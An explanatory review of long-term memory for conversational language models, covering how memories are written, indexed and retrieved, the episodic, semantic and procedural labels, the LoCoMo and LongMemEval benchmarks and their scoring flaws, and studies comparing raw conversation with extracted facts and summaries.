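# Long-term memory for conversational language models: how memories are stored, indexed and retrieved, and what episodic, semantic and procedural stores each do

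## What does it mean for a conversational model to remember?

Long-term memory in a chatbot is text that a program saves during one conversation and gives to a language model during a later one. A large language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developers set during training, and chatting does not change them. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, call such models "stateless" because no information persists from one call to the next.

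The model bases each reply on its prompt, which is all the text the program sends it for that reply: the developer's instructions, the messages so far and the user's newest message. A chatbot can follow a conversation because the program resends the earlier messages each time. The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can handle at once. When the user opens a new chat, the program starts a new prompt, which includes nothing from the old conversation unless the developer has arranged for that.

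Developers could instead try to train what each user says into the weights. In *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, a preliminary report from IBM Research, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) judge this impractical to do user by user. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several experimental models that absorb new facts through trainable components. But both commercial assistants that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried for *LongMemEval*, a test of chat memory, kept a list of facts about the user.

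Suppose a user has had three sessions with a model, each a single continuous conversation. In March she says that she is vegetarian and is planning a trip to Lisbon. In June she mentions that she now eats fish. In September she asks for a restaurant. A good answer needs both earlier sessions, because she presumably still avoids meat but fish is now an option. It may also need the detail about Lisbon, if she is there when she asks. A model with only the September message in its prompt could suggest a steakhouse, because it has no information about her diet.

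The simplest approach is full context, or putting the entire history into every prompt. This works fine for three sessions, but histories grow. The ones Wu and colleagues compiled for their test run to about 115,000 tokens over around 50 sessions in the shorter version, and about 1.5 million tokens over 500 sessions in the longer one. The usual alternative is to store the history outside the model and pick out a few pieces of it for each prompt.

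### Write, index, retrieve, read

A store works in four steps. The first is writing, in which the program decides what to save from a conversation. It may save a whole round (one user message and the reply to it), a fact extracted from the round, or a summary. Each saved entry is called a memory item. From the March session, the program might save the user's message word for word, or only "User is vegetarian".

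Next, the system indexes the item by giving it something a search can match. Wu and colleagues describe a store as a long list of pairs, $(k_1, v_1), (k_2, v_2), \dots$, where the key $k$ is matched against the query and the value $v$ is the text passed to the model. The key and value are often the same text, but a short fact can also serve as the key to the full round it came from, so that the search uses the fact and the model still receives the original wording.

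The other two steps, retrieval and reading, happen when a question arrives. To retrieve, the program turns the September message into a query, ranks the items by how well their keys match, and takes the top few. The number it takes is also called $k$, a clash of notation found throughout the field. In the reading step, the program pastes the chosen items into the prompt and the model produces its reply from them.

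Cherif (2026), in *AgentMemBench*, a comparison of memory strategies, puts the same process into symbols, with indexing folded into the write step:

$$M_t = \text{Write}(M_{t-1}, u_t, a_t)$$
$$C_t = \text{Retrieve}(M_t, u_{t+1})$$
$$a_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(a \mid u_{t+1}, C_t)$$

Here $u_t$ and $a_t$ are the user's message and the assistant's reply in round $t$, $M_t$ is the store after that round, and $C_t$ is the text that the search returns. In the last line, the model samples its reply from a probability distribution that depends on the new message, the retrieved text and the weights $\theta$. The weights have no time index because they are the same in September as in March, so only $C_t$ can bring anything from the earlier sessions into the reply.

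Cherif illustrates why memory matters with a user who asks, in her ninth session, which book she had said in the first that she wanted to read. A program that keeps only the latest 16 turns has dropped the first session, so its model replies that it has no information. A program that searches a store of all turns finds the right one, and its model answers "Dune". The second program's prompt is longer, with 466 tokens of memory compared with 142 in the first.

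The program writes and indexes memories at write time, before anyone knows what the user will ask, and retrieves and reads them at read time, when the question is known. Any decision to discard information at write time therefore relies on a guess about future questions, and no later search can recover what was discarded.

### How the search compares texts

The older way to rank items is by the words they share with the query. BM25, the standard formula for this, adds up a score for each shared word. Rare words count for more than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. BM25 also lowers the scores of long items, which would otherwise match almost any query. It works well if the user asks about "my Lisbon trip", because few items in her store contain "Lisbon". But if she asks "Can you find me a restaurant for Friday?", it misses both "I'm vegetarian" and "I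 eat fish now", because neither shares a useful word with the question.

Dense retrieval gets around this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a separate, usually much smaller neural network computes it. The one in Cherif's experiments turns each turn of a conversation into 384 numbers. Training pushes such a network to give texts of similar meaning similar lists, so that one can treat each list as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and measure the angle between two arrows. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a query $q$ and a memory item $m$,

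$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i q_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Dividing by the lengths means only direction counts. Suppose each embedding has just two numbers, with the restaurant question at (3, 4), the June message about fish at (4, 3) and an old message about a broken printer at (4, −3). The fish message scores 24/25, or 0.96, and the printer message scores 0. The program computes the items' embeddings once, at write time, so at read time it only has to embed the question and compare it with them.

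Cosine similarity, however, doesn't account for when a message was written. "I'm vegetarian" and "I eat fish now" are both about diet, so both should score well against a question about restaurants. If the March message scores a little higher and the program takes only one item, the model will get only the outdated statement. Each item therefore has to keep its date. Wu and colleagues, for instance, sort the search results by timestamp before passing them to the model.

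Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a collection and adding the results to a prompt. In the standard version, as described in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025), a program cuts documents into chunks, embeds and indexes them, and retrieves the chunks most similar to the query. The documents are typically reference material such as Wikipedia. A conversational store uses the same method on what the user and the assistant have said. In the paper's main experiments, the prompt for each question contains the ten past utterances with the highest cosine similarity to the question, along with their dates.

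### Three kinds of memory, borrowed from psychology

People who build these stores usually sort them into episodic, semantic and procedural memory. *LangMem SDK for agent long-term memory*, an announcement from LangChain, which makes tools for such systems, gives a human example of each: remembering your first day at work is episodic, knowing that Python is a programming language is semantic, and knowing how to ride a bicycle is procedural.

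The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in a 1972 chapter. He defined episodic memory as memory for personal events and how they relate in time and place, and semantic memory as organized knowledge of words, concepts and the relations among them, with no date attached. In 1987 he wrote that the distinction "was not at all original" and explained how he came to name episodic memory. At a 1971 conference he had heard three papers on "semantic memory" and decided that their subject was not what psychologists had been studying since the 1880s. He needed a name for that older subject, found the word "nonepisodic" in a small book by S. Munsat, and dropped the prefix.

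Tulving's distinction between episodic and semantic memory left out procedural memory. Psychologists class it as a separate kind of memory, one that shows in skill and habit and that a person cannot simply recite. Tulving's semantic memory included "rules and algorithms" for manipulating symbols, some of which a developer today might well class as procedural.

Episodic, semantic and procedural memory came to language models from an older branch of AI. Soar, a program architecture modelled on theories of human thought, has three long-term memories. Its procedural memory holds if-then rules, its semantic memory holds facts, and its episodic memory holds sequences of the program's past behaviour. Sumers and colleagues adopted this design for language agents, which are systems that use a language model to choose actions. They also kept Soar's short-term working memory, which holds whatever the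 current step needs. In their framework, CoALA, episodic memory stores experience from earlier steps, semantic memory stores knowledge about the world and the agent itself, and procedural memory consists of the agent's code and the model's weights. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference on agent memory.

The analogy with human memory is loose. An agent's saved procedures are mostly text or code, and Hu and colleagues point out that the agent can inspect and edit them. A cyclist cannot do that with the skill of balancing. A better reason to keep the types separate is practical. Jayaram and colleagues observe that facts need updating, records of events should stay unchanged, and procedures need merging as experience accumulates. They also worry that some memories will crowd out others. In their example, a user once said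 "always target Java 11", but after a week of wordy logs in the same index, a search no longer finds that instruction.

### Two things called episodic

The labels mean different things in different papers. Terranova and colleagues call the retrieval of past utterances semantic memory, because it supplies the knowledge behind the model's answers. They use episodic memory to mean a collection of the model's earlier attempts at answering questions. Each entry holds a question, the model's answer, the correct answer and a reflection, which is a short text generated by the model about what went right or wrong. In one entry, the question is who supports a speaker named Caroline when she has a negative experience. The model's answer listed one friend, Melanie, along with "friends, others", but the correct answer was her mentors, family and friends. The reflection includes advice to look at the broader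 context next time. When a new question comes in, the program retrieves the three most similar entries as examples.

Meng, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the word the other way in *EnSIMem*, a memory system that indexes conversations by the people and things in them. They call the recall of past conversation episodic and use semantic memory for relatively stable facts. *MemMachine* (2026) likewise treats every conversational turn as an episode. This usage is closer to Tulving's, since an utterance with a speaker and a date is about as clear a case of a personal event as a chatbot can have. It arguably also fits Terranova and colleagues' own background section better, where they write that episodic memory "captures specific past interactions or experiences".

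Jayaram and colleagues also store conversation turns in semantic memory and keep episodic memory for records of tasks. LangChain's announcement lists both worked examples and summaries of past conversations under episodic memory, and its documentation adds that worked examples are the common form in practice. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) goes further, saying that episodic memory records "how to do things", which is nearly everyone else's definition of procedural memory.

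The fate of a single method shows how far the confusion goes. In *Reflexion* (2023), a model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the model writes a comment on it to use in the next trial. Later researchers have put those comments under almost every heading available:

| | Past conversation or events | Past attempts at tasks | *Reflexion*'s comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues | episodic | episodic | semantic |
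| Terranova and colleagues | semantic | episodic | episodic |
| Hu and colleagues | factual | experiential | experiential |
| Meng and colleagues | episodic | procedural | procedural |

Hu and colleagues argue that loosely defined terms have obscured the field, so they drop the psychologists' names for the top-level categories. Their "factual" memory keeps the agent consistent with what it has learned from users and the world, and their "experiential" memory helps it get better at tasks. This seems to be the division that matters. A finding that "episodic memory helps" could mean that a chatbot gives better answers when it can look up what the user said in March or when it can look up its own past mistakes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

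Two plainer names keep them apart. An event record is a dated account of what someone said or what happened. An attempt record is a past task together with the model's answer, the outcome and a comment on it. Semantic store will mean facts held apart from the occasion on which the user stated them, and procedural store will mean saved instructions, workflows or skills. Suppose that in September the assistant suggests a purely vegetarian restaurant and the user objects that she had hoped for fish. The stores might then contain the following:

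| Store | Contents after the September session |
|---|---|
| Event record | March: "I'm vegetarian, and I'm planning a trip to Lisbon." June: "I eat fish now." September: the request, the suggestion and her objection. |
| Semantic store | Eats fish but no meat. Planning a trip to Lisbon. |
| Procedural store | Before suggesting a place to eat, check the user's most recent statement about her diet, and ask which city she means if she has not said. |
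| Attempt record | Task: find a restaurant. Answer: a vegetarian one. Outcome: the user wanted fish. Reflection: "I relied on the March message and missed the one from June." |

With the event record, the model has to reconcile the March and June entries when the user asks a question. The semantic store reconciles them once, in June, and can get it wrong. A program that replaces "vegetarian" with "eats fish" has lost the rule about meat. The semantic store has also lost the date of the Lisbon plan, which may be long over by September. The attempt record could not have helped with the first restaurant request because it did not yet contain any.

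## How is long-term memory tested, and what do the scores mean?

Researchers test a memory system by giving it a dated history of conversations, asking questions about that history and comparing the replies with reference answers. Most of the scores in memory papers come from two such tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Their questions are about what someone said or did, so they test event records and semantic stores. Neither measures whether a model gets better at a task with practice, which is what attempt records and procedural stores are for.

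### LoCoMo

Maharana, Lee, Tulyakov and colleagues used pairs of language-model agents to generate the LoCoMo conversations (*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, 2024). Each agent had a persona and a timeline of causally connected life events, and the pair chatted over many sessions and sometimes exchanged images. Human annotators then edited the conversations for consistency. Later papers use a release of ten conversations. The conversations average about 27 sessions, 588 turns and 17,000 tokens each (Zheng, McKee and colleagues, *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks*, 2025), and most current models can easily read one that long in full.

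The release has 1,986 questions of five types. In the table, the questions about Nate and John come from LoCoMo, and the others are illustrative examples.

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop (one turn holds the answer) | 841 | What did Ana name her cat? |
| Temporal | 321 | When did Nate attend a cooking show? (On 14 September 2022 he said "last Monday".) |
| Multi-hop (the answer needs several turns) | 282 | Which countries has Ana visited? |
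| Open-domain (the answer needs inference or outside knowledge) | 96 | What might John's degree be in? |
| Adversarial (the conversation holds no answer) | 446 | What did Ben name his cat? (Only Ana has one.) |

Few of LoCoMo's 282 "multi-hop" questions are multi-hop in the usual sense, where the first fact tells you what to look for next. *PRISM* (2026) estimates from a hand check of 50 that about 17 of the 282 are, with a 95% interval of 6 to 47. Most of the others already contain the words that lead to the evidence.

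Most papers drop the adversarial questions and report scores on the other 1,540.

### LongMemEval

Wu and colleagues built LongMemEval around chats between a user and an assistant. They criticized LoCoMo partly because its questions never cover things an assistant said or facts that have since changed. They started from 164 user attributes, such as belongings and life events. A language model drafted questions, and human experts filtered and rewrote them all. For each piece of evidence, the researchers then simulated a chat in which the user reveals it only in passing. For example, a user who has just bought a car might ask for help with insurance. They mixed these chats with unrelated ones to make the shorter and longer versions of the history. Each of the 500 questions has its own history, whereas in LoCoMo about 200 questions share each conversation.

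The questions test five abilities. For the user who was planning a trip to Lisbon, they might look like this:

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Information extraction | Which city was I planning to visit? |
| Multi-session reasoning | How many trips have I told you about this year? |
| Knowledge updates | Do I eat fish? (Not in March, but yes since June.) |
| Temporal reasoning | How long after I said I was vegetarian did I mention eating fish? |
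| Abstention | What is my dog's name? (She has never mentioned a dog.) |

Information extraction also covers details the assistant mentioned in the chat and preferences that a good reply should respect. Only 30 of the 500 questions test abstention.

### Word overlap and LLM judges

Maharana and colleagues scored LoCoMo answers with token F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. Precision, $P$, is the share of the answer's words that are also in the reference. Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference's words that are also in the answer. F1 combines them:

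$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference answer about Nate is "12 September 2022", and a model replies: "Nate said that he went to one last Monday, which would be 12 September 2022." The reply contains all three words of the reference, so $R = 1$. But it has 15 words, so $P = 3/15 = 0.2$, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 1}{0.2 + 1} \approx 0.33$$

A model that replied "13 September 2022" would be wrong, but its token F1 would be 0.67, twice that of the correct reply, because two of its three words match the three-word reference answer.

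An LLM judge avoids this problem. A second language model receives the question, the reference and the reply, and marks the reply right or wrong. It should accept the long reply about Nate and reject the short one. The judge score is the percentage of replies marked right, while an F1 score is an average amount of word overlap. No formula converts one into the other. *Mem0* (2025), in which the company of that name presented its memory software, reports an F1 of 35.40 and a judge score of 49.91 for a rival, A-Mem, on the temporal questions.

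F1 and the judge's scores can rank systems in opposite orders. Zheng and colleagues ran several systems on LoCoMo, using the same small model to produce the answers. The memory system MemMachine beat full context on F1 (41.09 to 21.37) but lost to it on the judge's scores (33.70 to 46.69). *TEM* (2026) lists published results of both kinds in one table but warns that they do not form a common ranking.

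Judges also make mistakes, and how many depends on the prompt and the model. Wu and colleagues wrote separate judging prompts for different types of question and found that their judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. The usual judge for LoCoMo is the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) describes a test of that judge with deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions. The judge caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of answers that stayed on the right topic while missing every detail. This is a serious flaw in a memory test, because a system that finds the right conversation but not the right fact tends to give such answers.

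Researchers can also score the search separately from the answer, because both benchmarks label where the evidence is. The usual measure is recall@k, the share of the needed items that appear among the top $k$ results. It is harder to apply when a store has rewritten the original turns as facts or summaries. *Same Ranking, Different Winner* (2026) examines this problem and finds that the choice of what counts as a needed item can change which memory system scores best.

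### Swapped category names

LoCoMo scores by question type are often misleading about what a memory system is good at, because many papers have misnamed the types.

The dataset marks each question with a code from 1 to 5. Maharana and colleagues list the question types in a different order from the codes and don't say which code stands for which type, so the codes are easy to mislabel. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What is Missing*, correctly inferred the names from the number of questions in each category. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) gives the same names for the first four codes.

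| Code | Questions | Name if the orders matched | Correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | single-hop | multi-hop |
| 2 | 321 | multi-hop | temporal |
| 3 | 96 | temporal | open-domain |
| 4 | 841 | open-domain | single-hop |
| 5 | 446 | adversarial | adversarial |

One version of *A-MEM* (2025), the paper on A-Mem, orders its columns as in the third column above. This seems to have caused a labelling error, because *Mem0* lists the system's F1 of 44.65 under "open domain", while a later version of the A-Mem paper, as quoted in *TEM*, lists it under single-hop. The "temporal" column in the earlier version most likely holds the score on the 96 open-domain questions.

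Anyone can check a table for this error, because the overall score has to equal the average of the category scores weighted by the number of questions. In *Mem0*, the memory service Zep has 61.70 for single-hop, 41.35 for multi-hop, 76.60 for open domain and 49.31 for temporal, with 65.99 overall. With the correct counts for those names, the average would be 56.3. The published total only comes out if "open domain" has 841 questions, "single-hop" 282 and "multi-hop" 96:

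$$\frac{841(76.60) + 321(49.31) + 282(61.70) + 96(41.35)}{1540} \approx 65.99$$

So only "temporal" is correct among the four names in that table. The same check shows that the 92.07 *HyMem* (2026) reports for "temporal" is actually its score on the 841 single-hop questions. *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (October 2026) still described simple open-domain questions as dominating LoCoMo, which has only 96 of them.

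The "temporal" and "open domain" scores in Terranova and colleagues' work appear to have the same problem. This is unconfirmed, so it is safer not to draw conclusions from those two labels.

### Errors in the answer key

Penfield Labs also checked LoCoMo's reference answers and found errors that affect scores in 99 of the 1,540 questions (6.4%). One reference answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the image caption describes a red sports car. The model name appears only in the search term an annotator used to find the photo, and memory systems don't receive that term. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. Annotators for *LazyMem* (2026) found a similar error rate of about 6%, with 19 faulty references in a set of 314 LoCoMo questions.

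The open-domain questions are also hard to score, since several answers may be defensible. The reference answer for John's degree is "Political science, Public administration, Public affairs". The system in *Mnemosyne* (2025) answered "Mechanical Engineering", and the judge marked it wrong, though the system's developers say there was a clear argument for that answer. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) objects that such questions test reasoning more than memory. It also mentions a few reports of label errors in LongMemEval.

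### Ten conversations, and no trick questions

If LoCoMo's 1,540 questions were independent, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. But each conversation has about 154 questions, and a system that stores one conversation badly will get many of them wrong, so the true margin is probably wider. Even if the 96 open-domain questions were independent, their margin would be around ten points. Randomness in the model's answers adds further uncertainty. For example, three identical runs of *HyMem* scored 89.55, 88.50 and 87.86.

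It is also easy to tune a system to ten conversations. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) acknowledges that the method's developers could see all ten while they worked, so its LoCoMo scores do not show how the method would do on unseen data. Zheng and colleagues trained their search agent on one conversation and tested it on the other nine, which is better, though all ten came from the same generator.

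Leaving out the adversarial questions hides false recall, where a model "remembers" something that never happened. It also means that a system isn't penalized for always guessing. The case for leaving them out is that they lack proper reference answers, and *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) points out that the usual rule gives a point for replying that no information is available, so a system that had lost all its memories could do very well on them.

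*Route to Remember* (2026) kept the adversarial questions in. All the approaches it compared did badly on them, and the best approach scored about 47% across all five categories. Adding a step that checks an answer and regenerates it if necessary raised the adversarial score to 73.1% and the overall score to 60.4%.

Software for scoring these questions has been both too strict and too lenient. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) found that a function in Mem0's benchmark code marks every reply wrong when the reference answer is empty, so a correct refusal can't earn a point. The developers of AutoMem, another memory system, admitted that their scoring code had awarded a "fake 100%" on the adversarial questions. They now use an LLM judge for that category and report 95.74%.

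### Mem0 against Zep

The best-known dispute over LoCoMo is between Mem0 and Zep, two companies that sell memory software. Mem0's product extracts facts from conversations, and Zep's builds a graph of facts with dates. In its 2025 paper, Mem0 reported scores of 66.88% for its own product, 68.44% for a version with a graph, and 65.99% for Zep.

Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* replied that Mem0 had set Zep up incorrectly by labelling both speakers as the user and adding dates to the message text instead of using Zep's field for them. With its own set-up, Zep measured 75.14%, having first published a higher figure before correcting a calculation error. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, a page by another developer, gives the earlier figure as 84% and says Mem0 responded by accusing Zep of misconfiguring Mem0's system.

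Other testers have not settled the matter. Memori Labs, a third vendor, scored Zep well above Mem0. *MemStrata* (2026) gave a locally run Qwen model the evidence that Zep retrieved and got a much lower score than Zep reports. More recently, Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* and Zep's *Agent memory built for production* have reported far higher scores.

| Who ran the test | Mem0 on LoCoMo | Zep on LoCoMo |
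|---|---|---|
| *Mem0* (2025) | 66.88 (68.44 with graph) | 65.99 |
| Zep, in its reply | – | 75.14 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 37.66 | – |
| Memori Labs | 62.47 | 79.09 |
| *MemStrata* | – | 59.29 |
| Mem0, 2026 | 92.5 | – |
| Zep, current page | 91.6 | 94.7 |

Some of these differences come from newer versions of the products, but scores also depend heavily on the model that answers the questions, its prompt, the judge and the amount of retrieved text. For instance, Zheng and colleagues got their low score for Mem0 using a model with only 7 billion parameters. Hebb Mind says that Mem0's score of 91.6% can't be reproduced with Mem0's public code. Neither Mem0 nor Hebb Mind is neutral, since both have products to promote.

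The most informative comparisons therefore come from within a single experiment, where researchers change the memory but keep the model, prompt and judge the same. Even then, a difference of one or two points on LoCoMo means little.

### Current scores and newer tests

A 2026 leaderboard on Mem0's website lists LoCoMo scores of 96.1% for ZeroMemory, 94.7% for Zep, 92.5% for Mem0 and 92.2% for ByteRover. The first two are marked as claims. On LongMemEval, *MemStrata* reports 95% and Mem0 reports 94.4%. GPT-4o scored 60.6% on the same benchmark in 2024, when Wu and colleagues gave it each of the shorter histories in full.

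The two highest LoCoMo scores are above 93.6%, the most that Penfield Labs calculates a perfect system could get with the faulty answer key. A score of 94.7% means about 1,458 correct answers, but only 1,441 questions have sound reference answers. If the audit is right, the judge must have accepted at least 17 answers to questions with faulty references. This could happen with a lenient judge, without any cheating by the developer, but scores this high are weak evidence of how well a system remembers.

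How a paper scores answers can affect its result more than any recent improvement. The title of *MemStrata* gives 90.91% "source-aware accuracy" on LoCoMo, but the paper's primary score on the same 1,540 questions is 78.25%. That primary score is 87.99% on single-hop questions, 81.31% on temporal, 56.38% on multi-hop and 46.88% on open-domain. Combining evidence is evidently still much harder for this system than finding a single fact. *TEM*, which uses smaller models and a strict judge, reports overall LoCoMo scores of 27.5% to 37.5%.

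Newer tests are meant to measure what LoCoMo and LongMemEval miss. LoCoMo-Plus adds questions in which the cue does not resemble the memory it should bring up. In an example from Penfield Labs, a user says "I just adopted a rescue dog" and in a later session asks what kind of pet food to buy. The two messages share no content words, and the user never asks the model to recall anything. The scorer checks whether the reply respects what the user said earlier, instead of comparing it with a fixed answer. But LoCoMo-Plus also keeps LoCoMo's original 1,540 questions, including all 99 errors.

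MemoryAgentBench gives an agent information gradually over many turns and tests what the agent can do with it. Cherif's *AgentMemBench* counts the tokens each memory strategy adds to the prompt, so that a strategy's accuracy can be weighed against the extra tokens it uses. BEAM tests ten memory abilities on histories of up to 10 million tokens. The longest far exceed the context windows that can now hold LongMemEval's shorter version.

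*Ground Truth First* (2026) proposes building a test by fixing the facts first, including when each one starts and stops being true, and then generating conversations from them. The correct answer for any date then follows from the list of facts. LoCoMo's makers instead generated the conversations first and derived the answers from them, which left room for mistakes in the answer key.

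## Should a store keep the raw conversation, extracted facts or summaries?

The evidence so far favours saving the raw conversation. Adding extracted facts or summaries can help, but in most controlled comparisons a store that holds only facts or only summaries leads to worse answers.

### Three ways to write the same sessions

The method that takes the least computation is to cut a conversation into chunks and save each one word for word, without calling a language model. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) used chunks of three turns, with the speakers' names and a timestamp. For the user who was vegetarian in March and eating fish by June, the store would hold both statements as she typed them, along with the assistant's replies. In September, the search has to find both chunks, and the model has to reconcile them.

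Fact extraction does more of this work in advance. Yuan and colleagues built a version of Mem0's method, which runs in three steps:

1. After each session, a language model lists the facts in it, each worded to make sense on its own. It labels each fact with a speaker and a type, such as event, preference or plan.
2. For each new fact, the program uses embeddings to find similar facts already in the store.
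3. The model compares the new fact with those and chooses to add it, use it to update an old one, or skip it as redundant.

In March the store is empty, so the model adds "The user is vegetarian" and "The user is planning a trip to Lisbon". In June it compares "The user eats fish" with "The user is vegetarian" and, if it reconciles them correctly, updates the old fact to "The user eats fish but no meat". If the user mentions in August that she still avoids meat, the model may skip that as redundant, leaving no record that this was still true in August. The assistant's suggestions for Lisbon may not be in the store at all. The extraction prompt itself includes the warning that "missing a fact means it's lost forever".

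Summarising takes one model call per session and turns the whole session into a paragraph. The March session might become "The user, a vegetarian, asked for help with a trip to Lisbon, and the assistant suggested places to stay", without the names of the places. Summarising the June session is riskier, because if the user mentioned fish in passing while asking about a broken printer, the summary may cover only the printer. Yuan and colleagues modelled this method on MemGPT, a system that manages a model's prompt much as an operating system manages a computer's memory, but they copied only part of it. According to *RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026), MemGPT compresses key details into a fixed-size block and moves the raw history elsewhere, whereas Yuan and colleagues' version keeps only the summaries.

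*Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) measured how many of the words in the reference answers survive in a store. Extracted facts made the right entry easier to find but lost 14.5% more of these words than the original dialogue did.

Stored notes can also lose distinctions of grammar. "I am working at Corvida" suggests a job that may be temporary, but the note is likely to say "The user works at Corvida". In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) tested 381 pairs of statements that differed only in this way. In 210 pairs, the models writing the notes lost the "-ing" form but kept the simple present, and the reverse never happened. It is less clear that this does harm. GLM-5.2 acted without checking with the user on 64% of the "works" notes it read and 40% of the "is working" notes. Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller gap, another model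 showed the opposite, and others showed none.

### Rounds, sessions and facts on LongMemEval

Wu and colleagues compared stored units on the longer version of LongMemEval, adjusting for how much text each put into the prompt. Single rounds beat whole sessions when GPT-4o wrote the answers, and did about as well as sessions with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Without that adjustment, when GPT-4o was given five items of either kind, it scored 67.0% with sessions and 61.5% with rounds, presumably because five sessions contain far more text.

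Replacing rounds or sessions with summaries or facts lowered accuracy, which the researchers attributed to lost information. But facts consistently helped with questions that span several sessions. The researchers think this is because extraction puts the same kind of information from every session into a simple, uniform format. To answer "How many trips have I told you about this year?", a model can count one-line facts about trips more easily than read ten chats that each mention a trip in passing. Llama 3.1 8B did the extraction, and a stronger model would probably have lost less information.

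LongMemEval also tested two commercial assistants that stored facts, ChatGPT and Coze, in August 2024, using 97 questions about short histories of three to six sessions. GPT-4o scored 91.8% when it could read the whole history, but ChatGPT running on GPT-4o scored 57.7% and Coze 33.0%. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on, and Coze often failed to record things the user revealed only indirectly. Both failures happen when the assistant saves memories, before it tries to retrieve them. The scores are too old to describe today's products.

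### Does searching matter more than writing?

Yuan and colleagues concluded that the search method matters much more than the write method. They tested every combination of their three write methods and three search methods on LoCoMo's 1,540 non-adversarial questions. GPT-5-mini extracted the facts, wrote the summaries and answered each question with five memory items in its prompt. The search methods were cosine similarity, BM25 and a hybrid that pooled the top ten items from each of the other two and had GPT-5.2 choose the best five. An LLM judge marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human annotators on 92% of a sample of 200.

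| Accuracy (%) | Cosine | BM25 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Average | 73.4 | 57.1 | 77.2 |
| Best minus worst write method | 7.8 | 13.3 | 7.8 |

The averages for the search methods span 20 points, while the paper reports an effect of only 3 to 8 points for the write method. However, the bottom row, calculated from the paper's scores, shows the write methods 13.3 points apart under BM25, which is outside that range.

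BM25's poor results account for most of the 20-point span. Cosine and hybrid search differ by 3.8 points on average, while the write methods differ by 7.8 points with either search method. Extracted facts with cosine search score 72.2%. Switching from there to raw chunks would add 5.7 points and remove the model calls at write time. Switching to hybrid search instead would add 5.1 points but require an extra model call for every question.

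Some of the hybrid's gain may come from using GPT-5.2 to review the candidates first, since it is a stronger model than the one that answered the questions.

The researchers' analysis of wrong answers doesn't settle the question either. They attributed most errors to retrieval. These errors affected between 11.4% and 46.3% of all questions, depending on the set-up, compared with 3.9% to 8.1% where the model had a relevant memory and still answered wrongly. But they counted a failure as a retrieval failure even if the store had never contained the needed detail. If the June summary leaves out the fish, no search can find it, yet the error still counts as a retrieval failure. They acknowledge that they did not measure write-time loss separately. The judge also tended to attribute failures to retrieval. Human annotators attributed 39 of 200 sampled failures to poor use of a relevant memory,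 but the judge attributed 16 of those to retrieval.

The study supports storing raw chunks, which beat facts under all three search methods and beat summaries under two. Summaries did better under BM25, possibly because they pack in more words for a query to match. However, five chunks usually contain more text than five facts, so raw text may have had an unfair advantage.

### Changing only what the store holds

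*Fidelity Before Structure* (Tao An, 2026) addressed that doubt with a more tightly controlled experiment. It took CogCanvas, a system that extracts items such as decisions, events and relationships, and replaced those items with raw chunks while keeping the search, the answering model and the judge the same.

| Accuracy (%) | Raw chunks | Extracted items |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, multi-hop, temporal and open-domain | 43.9 | 28.0 |
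| LoCoMo, single-hop | 82.6 | 49.3 |
| LongMemEval, shorter version | 67.4 | 45.4 |

Both stores supplied up to 15 items per question, and the raw chunks were two to four times as long as the extracted items. Allowing 60 extracted items raised their score on the first row from 28.0% to only 29.2%, so the amount of text explains little of the gap. In another test, An deleted words from the raw chunks at random. Accuracy fell from 43.9% to 35.5% when four-fifths of the text remained, and to 9.0% when one-fifth remained.

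This experiment also casts doubt on the exception for questions that span several sessions. On those questions in LongMemEval, raw chunks scored 62.8% and extracted facts 34.7%, whereas Wu and colleagues found that facts did better. The two teams extracted facts differently and used different versions of the benchmark, so facts may help with such questions only if the extraction is thorough. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) found that less selective extraction kept more of what later questions need.

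The size of the loss varies widely. Facts scored 4 to 10 points lower than raw chunks in the study by Yuan and colleagues, and 16 to 33 points lower in the table above. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* reports that replacing raw text with short facts cut the score on MemoryAgentBench from 48.3% to 28.7%. Scores fell most on tasks where the model has to learn from examples in the text, probably because extraction broke the examples up.

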